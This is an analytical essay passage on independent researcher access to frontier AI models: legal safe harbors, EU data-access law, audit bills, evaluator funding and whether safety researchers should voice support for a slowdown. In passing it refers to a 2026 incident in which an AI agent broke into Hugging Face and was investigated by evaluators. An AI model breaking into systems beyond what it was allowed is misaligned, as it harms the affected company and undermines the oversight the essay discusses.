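Someone who tests released models from an ordinary account doesn't need special access, but she still depends on the company not to sue her or close the account. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Companies would also let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers before testing began, or at least give researchers a fair appeal if they lost their accounts. Letting an outside body vouch for researchers would take part of the decision about who can test away from the company, which none of the American laws does.

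Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor for people who look for security flaws to cover research on model safety, but left the scope unclear. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) later found that few developers had a sufficient appeals process and that legal risk might still deter researchers despite the existing safe harbors. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt.

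Lawmakers have done less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have let researchers get around technical locks on AI systems to study bias and other harms. It thought that the companies' terms of service caused most of the difficulty, and that copyright law couldn't fix this. The Illinois bill protects employees who report dangers, and the FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Neither stops a company from banning an outsider. The European Code restrains retaliation, but only against evaluators a company has accepted.

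A legal safe harbor could be more valuable to campaigners than any of the audit laws, because most campaigners have no inside access to protect but many have user accounts. But the existing safe harbors are mostly company policies, which a company could rewrite if it became angry enough.

### What social media researchers won

The EU already gives researchers a legal right to data from another industry. Article 40 of the 2022 Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks to society can ask these companies for public data, such as posts and the number of people who saw them, and can apply to a national regulator for internal data.

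The regulator decides which researchers qualify. A researcher has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure and publish her results free of charge. None of these conditions concerns her opinions. The platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security problem, but the regulator rules on the objection. Under such a law, a company couldn't turn away a qualified researcher for signing a letter against the company.

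The Commission proposed this right in December 2020, eight months before Facebook disabled the New York University researchers' accounts. Its draft covered only academics, but the final law also covers some nonprofit researchers. Facebook's conduct may have helped broaden the law, since supporters of a broader right could point to it.

Getting the data has been much harder. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for forbidding eligible researchers to collect public data and putting needless obstacles in front of those who applied for access. X challenged the decision in court. In February 2025, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International won a German court order for public data about that month's election, but X contested it, and the election was over before the courts had settled the matter. Elon Musk controls both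 X and xAI, so the owner of at least one frontier AI company has already resisted a researcher-access law.

Other platforms gave researchers more access, but not reliably. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. Researchers could request internal data under the law only from 29 October 2025, three years after it passed, so any research that relies on such requests is at most about a year old.

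A law like the Digital Services Act, but for AI, could let a regulator approve researchers to run experiments on closed models through a secure interface. The Act won't do this. Even if the Commission applies it to ChatGPT's search feature, researchers would get data about that service and its risks, but probably no access to the model's internals. Delay would also do more damage in AI. Roughly three years separate GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, and a researcher who waited that long to study GPT-4 would have had her findings too late to warn anyone.

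### Did slowdown campaigners bring these laws about?

The push for these bills mostly did not come from slowdown campaigners. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that wants a competitive market of AI verifiers, says it developed the idea of licensed verification organisations and promoted it to lawmakers. *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, supports at least part of this claim by naming Fathom as the source of SB 813. Fathom describes its aims as trust, safety and innovation. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in its announcement of the FRONTIER Act, quotes a supporter who praises the bill for protecting the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

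Legislators were evidently willing to require outside checks before any AI agent had broken into another company, so the alarm of the summer of 2026 can't explain all these laws either. The European Code dates from July 2025. Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June 2026, and Illinois's governor signed the audit requirement on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

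Among the campaign groups, the Future of Life Institute has the best claim to credit for the AI Act's coverage of general-purpose AI. It urged European lawmakers to add that coverage well before it published the 2023 pause letter, and they eventually did. But at that stage it was arguing about the scope of a regulation, and many other groups wanted the same change.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed both California bills of 2026, which suggests that campaigners did not force these laws on unwilling companies. Sam Liccardo, a congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large AI developers as well as safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. The companies may prefer a single set of standards to many different demands, or they may expect customers to trust an approved verifier more than a company's own tests.

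Their support for the California bills committed them to little, however, because neither bill requires developers to give outsiders access. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual outside audits and made large developers liable for some serious harms. It had several objections, including that safety rules should be federal, so its opposition doesn't show that it minded the audits in particular. Anthropic was cautiously favourable after amendments, and the governor vetoed the bill. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, called two years later for a pause on frontier training. So at least one person who now wants a pause was helping to push for mandatory audits before the industry accepted the idea.

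Companies are likely to resist a law most where it would take decisions away from them. An audit by a firm the company chooses takes some money and a few weeks of staff time, but the company would lose control if a regulator could send in a hostile academic or a verifier could trigger a suspension. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier that power, so the companies' response to Trahan's rewritten version will be a better test of their attitude than their support for California's voluntary scheme.

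## Should researchers stay quiet to protect their access?

Researchers who want AI development to slow down shouldn't mislead people about that view to protect their access, but they have no general duty to campaign. Because the law guarantees them little access, speaking up carries some risk. Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on whom the companies would punish. A team that thinks only of its own access may stay quiet even when speaking up would help the whole field.

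### Is silence a form of lying?

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, October 2023) argued that staying quiet is often dishonest. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour ran Conjecture, an AI company in London, and had been asking politicians, investors and safety researchers to support a halt to progress towards AGI. They wrote that too many people told them a halt would be great but wasn't feasible, and that anyone who asked for one would lose credibility. These people instead asked for something milder and took care not to say anything strictly false. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying". They said that some safety people hid their beliefs to keep their ties with AI companies, which they hoped to influence from inside.

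Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then housed the project that became METR, had called such policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour complained that people they tried to persuade now replied that most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to keep scaling. On this account, each person who stays quiet makes it harder for everyone else to speak. They accused Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, of "the loudest silence". They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to announce that all AGI progress would stop in a sane world. They admitted that people who spoke honestly would suffer for it at first.

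Christiano answered in the comments that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this seemed costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. His reply answers the charge of concealment better than the complaint about emphasis, because a politician who had heard only about scaling policies wouldn't have known that one of their best-known supporters saw advantages in going slower.

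Ryan Greenblatt, who three years later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, called the post misleading and needlessly adversarial. He doubted that the people it accused believed, as it claimed, that everyone had a more than 10% chance of dying unless all AGI progress stopped. He thought many of them expected other policies to bring the risk below 10%. He believed that good scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could bring it below 5%, partly by forcing a stop when one appeared necessary.

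Greenblatt also found "pause" too vague. If companies stopped training larger models while chips and algorithms kept improving, they could catch up quickly once the pause ended. He thought a pause in hardware would be much more useful but extremely hard to arrange. Someone with these views can't honestly answer yes or no to a pause without explaining further. But Greenblatt agreed that people and organisations, especially AI companies, should state clearly what they think about the risk and what policy they would ideally want.

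Another commenter objected that people close to the companies had made Leahy and Alfour's job easier, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said publicly that AI might be catastrophic and campaigners constantly quoted them. Someone suggested in reply that AI researchers would have taken the danger seriously anyway once they saw what the models could do.

Leahy and Alfour are right about someone who privately wants a halt and lets a senator believe otherwise. Their post is much less convincing as a description of the field, because it gives little evidence of what the people they accuse believed in private. A researcher who hides her support for a halt may say the same things in public as one who honestly doubts that a halt would work.

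Eli Tyre proposed a more practical test in the discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. While assessing grants, he had talked to people working on AI policy. He guessed that many of them worried more about AI taking over but warned legislators about AI-designed bioweapons because those sounded more plausible. He didn't call this lying, since the danger they described was real and people in politics leave things out all the time. He would call it lying if they understated their fear of a takeover when asked about it directly. By the same test, a researcher needn't bring up her support for a slowdown in every meeting with a company, but she shouldn't deny it when asked.

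### Bensinger and Alexander in 2026

Rob Bensinger, who has worked on communications at MIRI, made a similar accusation on X in 2026. He thought effective altruists, in particular Dario Amodei and some people around Open Philanthropy, had been too strategic in their public statements. He said they played down their fears to seem credible and saved their influence for later. He argued that society has trouble understanding a danger when many specialists are visibly managing what they say, so experts should either say more or less everything they think or leave the conversation.

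Scott Alexander, who had warned in 2022 against making enemies of AI companies, replied that these people had been quite open. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of disaster at 50% and said the world would probably pause AI development if everyone thought as he did. According to Alexander, Karnofsky and Amodei didn't believe that every plan except a pause was hopeless, which was why they hadn't said so. He thought the safety movement needed a portfolio of desperate strategies, with some people campaigning and others working inside the companies, and he accused MIRI and some other pause supporters of sabotaging everyone else's part of it.

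Bensinger then apologised for seeming to criticise everyone at Open Philanthropy and for blurring several groups together, and Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. Their remaining disagreement was close to the one from 2023. Bensinger thought people were hiding their views, while Alexander thought they simply disagreed with Bensinger.

Other safety researchers who joined in disagreed about whether anyone had pressured researchers to play down their concerns. One said he had never felt such pressure from Open Philanthropy's AI staff. Another, whose organisation had lost Open Philanthropy's funding, said the funder had stopped supporting almost everyone who campaigned bluntly. The first thought this was a poor summary of its decisions. Their dispute suggests that some quiet researchers may fear their funders more than the AI companies. For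 a small nonprofit, losing its main grant would usually be worse than losing early access to a model.

### How access can bias people without a threat

A company doesn't have to threaten anyone to affect what researchers say. *What just happened?* gives an unusually frank example. Its author, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, was looking back at how little the alignment community used to criticise AI companies. On rereading an old post on the subject, the author discovered that they had voted strongly against it, probably, they write, because they feared the community would alienate OpenAI. The author also remembers "flinching away" from the thought that Sam Altman's arguments might not be sincere.

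This is one person's memory, influenced by later disillusionment with the whole field. But people have less reason to invent an embarrassing motive for themselves than for their opponents, so it is better evidence than Holly Elmore's guesses about why others reject a pause. The author doesn't mention any warning from OpenAI, and seems to have been motivated by wanting to stay on good terms with the company.

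Independent evaluators have more concrete reasons to want good relations with AI companies. METR gets model access and free usage from the companies it judges, so its investigations depend on agreements with them.

Those agreements also limit what evaluators can say, most obviously by giving companies redaction rights. Evaluators add their own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality and covers the organisation's relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding, as well as access to models. The policy is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it might prevent an employee who thought that a relationship with a company was making METR too gentle from explaining why in public.

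Friendships can have a similar effect. When Greenblatt criticised Leahy and Alfour in 2023, he disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups they had attacked. In 2026 one critic argued that Greenblatt's position prevented him from being openly hostile to one of OpenAI's research leaders. But Greenblatt had drafted a proposal against designs that OpenAI staff were discussing, and OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected him of a leak, both of which were unlikely to please the company.

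Researchers' career hopes are harder to observe. Beth Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies. Some of its researchers may apply for jobs at companies whose models they have tested. That prospect might make them kinder in their reports, though a company with a serious safety team could also be impressed by a researcher who found something its own staff had missed.

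The critic who wrote about Greenblatt thought the alignment community as a whole was too lenient. In the critic's view, researchers know and like many company employees, so they treat the companies as well-meaning partners who need only some polite questions. The critic wanted evaluators to turn down work if a company sets the scope and won't let them disclose the limits, and wanted less praise for companies that are only partly open. The critic conceded that harsh pressure could make companies more secretive, especially if it fell hardest on the most transparent ones.

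The evaluators' conduct in 2026 gives this criticism mixed support. After OpenAI commented on their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood changed its emphasis and tone. An evaluator might do that to keep a company happy or because the company had pointed out an unfair sentence. But in December, Apollo said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which is the kind of disclosure the critic wanted. A better test for leniency would be to give the same evidence to reviewers who have no ties to the company and don't know the evaluators' conclusions, then compare the two sets of judgements.

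### Who pays the evaluators?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), Joe Bak-Coleman questioned whether the evaluators are independent at all. He looked at the 12 member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had demanded "meaningfully independent" evaluators in an open letter. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

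One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser at Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same network with oil companies in place of AI companies. He then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

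Neither the Forum nor its members appear to have published a direct reply. METR's account of its funding answers part of the criticism. METR says it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction, and it promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it hasn't been able to remove. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, so its money doesn't all come from effective altruists, but they also include pooled funds from Longview. The donation rule, as METR words it, doesn't mention investors, who may have far more money than employees at stake in a company's success.

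Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have given away their shares or that some researchers have changed their minds about their former employers. He replies that his point is about the structure of the connections and how the public sees it. That is a reasonable point about trust, but a map of connections can't show whether they bias research toward reassurance or alarm. A donor might welcome a reassuring report because they own AI shares, or an alarming one because they fear extinction. Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank claim, so he presumably worries about alarmism at least as much as leniency.

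Charging the companies for evaluations wouldn't remove the problem. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should get fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Paid evaluators could rely less on philanthropists, but they would depend on the companies for income as well as access. Governments could pay instead, but evaluators would then have reason to please officials.

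If the head of an evaluator campaigns for a pause, people who already suspect the organisation of alarmism have another reason to distrust its findings. An evaluator might therefore stay out of campaigns to keep the public's trust, even if no company would punish it for campaigning.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a team's interests can differ from those of its field. Suppose a research team's access is worth 10 units to alignment research, and campaigning for a slowdown carries a 20% risk of losing it. The expected loss is 2 units. If the campaign succeeds, the whole field gains 100 units, so each percentage point added to the chance of success is worth 1 unit. Campaigning therefore benefits the field on balance if it raises that chance by more than 2 percentage points.

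If the companies would blame everyone in alignment research, 100 units of access are at risk instead of 10. The expected loss rises to 20 units, so the campaign has to raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. The threshold is the same if only the team's access is at risk but the team considers only its own share of the benefit. If that share is 10 of the 100 units of benefit, each percentage point is worth 0.1 units to the team, and it needs more than 20 points to make up for an expected loss of 2 units.

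| Access at risk | Benefit counted | Expected cost | Increase in the chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's 10 units | The field's 100 units | 2 units | More than 2 points |
| The field's 100 units | The field's 100 units | 20 units | More than 20 points |
| The team's 10 units | The team's own 10 units | 2 units | More than 20 points |

If the team's campaigning would raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and the companies would punish only the team, the field would gain 5 units and lose an expected 2. The team itself would gain only half a unit and lose the same 2, so it would keep quiet if it considered only its own interests. If the companies would punish everyone, the same campaign would gain the field 5 units but lose it 20, so the team should keep quiet for its colleagues' sake. Because the team is silent in both cases, an observer couldn't tell from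 its silence alone whether it was hurting the field or protecting it.

Other people could change the team's decision by covering part of its loss. In the 5-point case, the team would benefit overall if a funder or another lab promised to replace more than three-quarters of whatever it lost. For example, colleagues with similar access could include the team's researchers in their projects. Money alone would help less, because it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

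Teams could also speak together. Suppose there are ten such teams, and one team campaigning alone would achieve almost nothing, but all ten together would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points. If all ten campaigned, each would gain 3 units against an expected loss of 2, but none would want to go first. Leahy and Alfour's complaint about coordination makes most sense in a case like this. The staff letter of July 2026 avoided the problem of going first because the names of people at many companies appeared on it at once.

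The calculation leaves out most of the people who would benefit or suffer. If a slowdown prevented a catastrophe, its value to the public would be far greater than the 100 units, and including it would lower every threshold. On the other hand, campaigning might reduce the chance of a good outcome, as Alexander fears, and then it would be a mistake even for researchers who lost no access by it. The effect of one more person campaigning is probably the hardest number to estimate, and researchers who disagree only about that number can reach opposite conclusions.

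### Four policies

A researcher who supports a slowdown can keep that view private. Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, may have done something similar at a Senate hearing in 2023. A senator asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Matheny said "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and listed measures he thought would help whether AGI was near or far. One commenter in the 2023 discussion believed Matheny was more worried than he let on, while another thought he was expressing honest uncertainty about timing. The senator asked about danger rather than a slowdown, and no company's model access was obviously at stake. Still, the example shows the main drawback of silence, which is that people who need an expert's opinion may have to guess it.

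Silence makes the most sense for someone who is undecided, or whose statement would put many colleagues' access at risk for little benefit. A junior researcher who depends on one mentor also has a good excuse for staying quiet. An evaluator in the middle of a short investigation may reasonably wait a few weeks to speak if the findings will matter more than her opinion, but each further delay is harder to justify.

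Researchers can instead state their personal views openly and keep their institution's work neutral. METR comes close to this, since Barnes openly favours a slower pace while METR's stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI's capabilities and risks. Evan Hubinger has done something similar at Anthropic. He wrote in the 2023 discussion that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, and he was still a scientist at the company three years later.

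Hubinger nevertheless opposed pressing other researchers to endorse a pause. He thought scientists had helped the climate cause by saying publicly that climate change was real, but that pressuring them to say environmentalism or shrinking the economy would solve it had done substantial harm. His position shows that someone can openly want to stop and still doubt that governments should try a generic pause.

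The main drawback of this policy is that outsiders may not separate a person's views from the institution's. When METR publishes an alarming result, a sceptic can point to Barnes's opinion and say she was bound to find it. But she would hold the same opinion if she kept it secret, and readers could not then take it into account. The policy works best when other people can check an organisation's methods and its leaders are senior enough to speak without asking permission. It is riskier for a new employee, whose manager may not accept that her views are only her own.

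People who want to do both research and campaigning can set up a separate organisation for each, but this can go wrong, as it did with Conjecture and ControlAI. In October 2023, ControlAI sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano giving his estimates of the danger, with a slogan against responsible scaling on the back. The group was anonymous at first, but it later named Andrea Miotti on its website as the campaign's director and said that he also worked at Conjecture.

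Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, thought the truck was probably an attack on him and asked Leahy and Alfour to explain any connection they had with the campaign. Another commenter thought it was a fairly normal piece of advocacy that quoted Christiano accurately. Either way, an undisclosed connection looks especially bad when people at one of the organisations are accusing others of hiding their beliefs. Running two organisations also means paying for two sets of staff and offices.

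Separating research from campaigning is more likely to protect researchers if the two organizations have different leaders and donors and disclose any links. It fails if executives blame the whole safety movement for the campaigning, as does Grace's suggestion of leaving campaigning to outsiders. Separation suits a research group that needs continued access and has supporters who want to lobby, as long as the researchers don't secretly direct the lobbying.

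Finally, researchers can campaign under their own names and their institution's. MIRI does this, and the main drawback so far has been conflict with other researchers rather than lost access. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* warns that MIRI's and other experts' messages tend to cancel out. If MIRI tells the public that aligning AI is close to impossible and other experts say it is difficult but achievable, people have an excuse to ignore both.

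Inexperienced campaigners can also damage other people's proposals. Tyre said newcomers to Washington might annoy congressional staff by misunderstanding what is politically possible. If a better-prepared group arrived six months later with nearly the same policy, the staff would already associate the policy with people who wasted their time. Tyre thought this effect was real, but that fear of it pushed everyone towards saying the same cautious things. He had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to worries about superintelligence. He expected such admissions to seem much less strange if 50 people from well-known organisations made them.

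Open advocacy is the best choice for researchers who have little access to lose, are confident that a slowdown would help, and know how to talk to legislators. It is a poor choice for an evaluator whose reports governments need to trust, even if no company objects to what the evaluator says.

For most researchers who depend on a company, the best starting point seems to be stating personal views while keeping institutional work neutral. This takes much less courage than campaigning and avoids the deception that Leahy and Alfour rightly object to. But Barnes and Hubinger had unusual standing, so a student can't infer from their experience how a fellowship mentor would react. Evaluators could make speaking safer for their junior staff by adding a clause to their next agreements with companies that lets individuals express opinions about the pace of AI, as long as they don't use confidential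 information. If a company refused, researchers would at least know clearly whether they could lose access by speaking.
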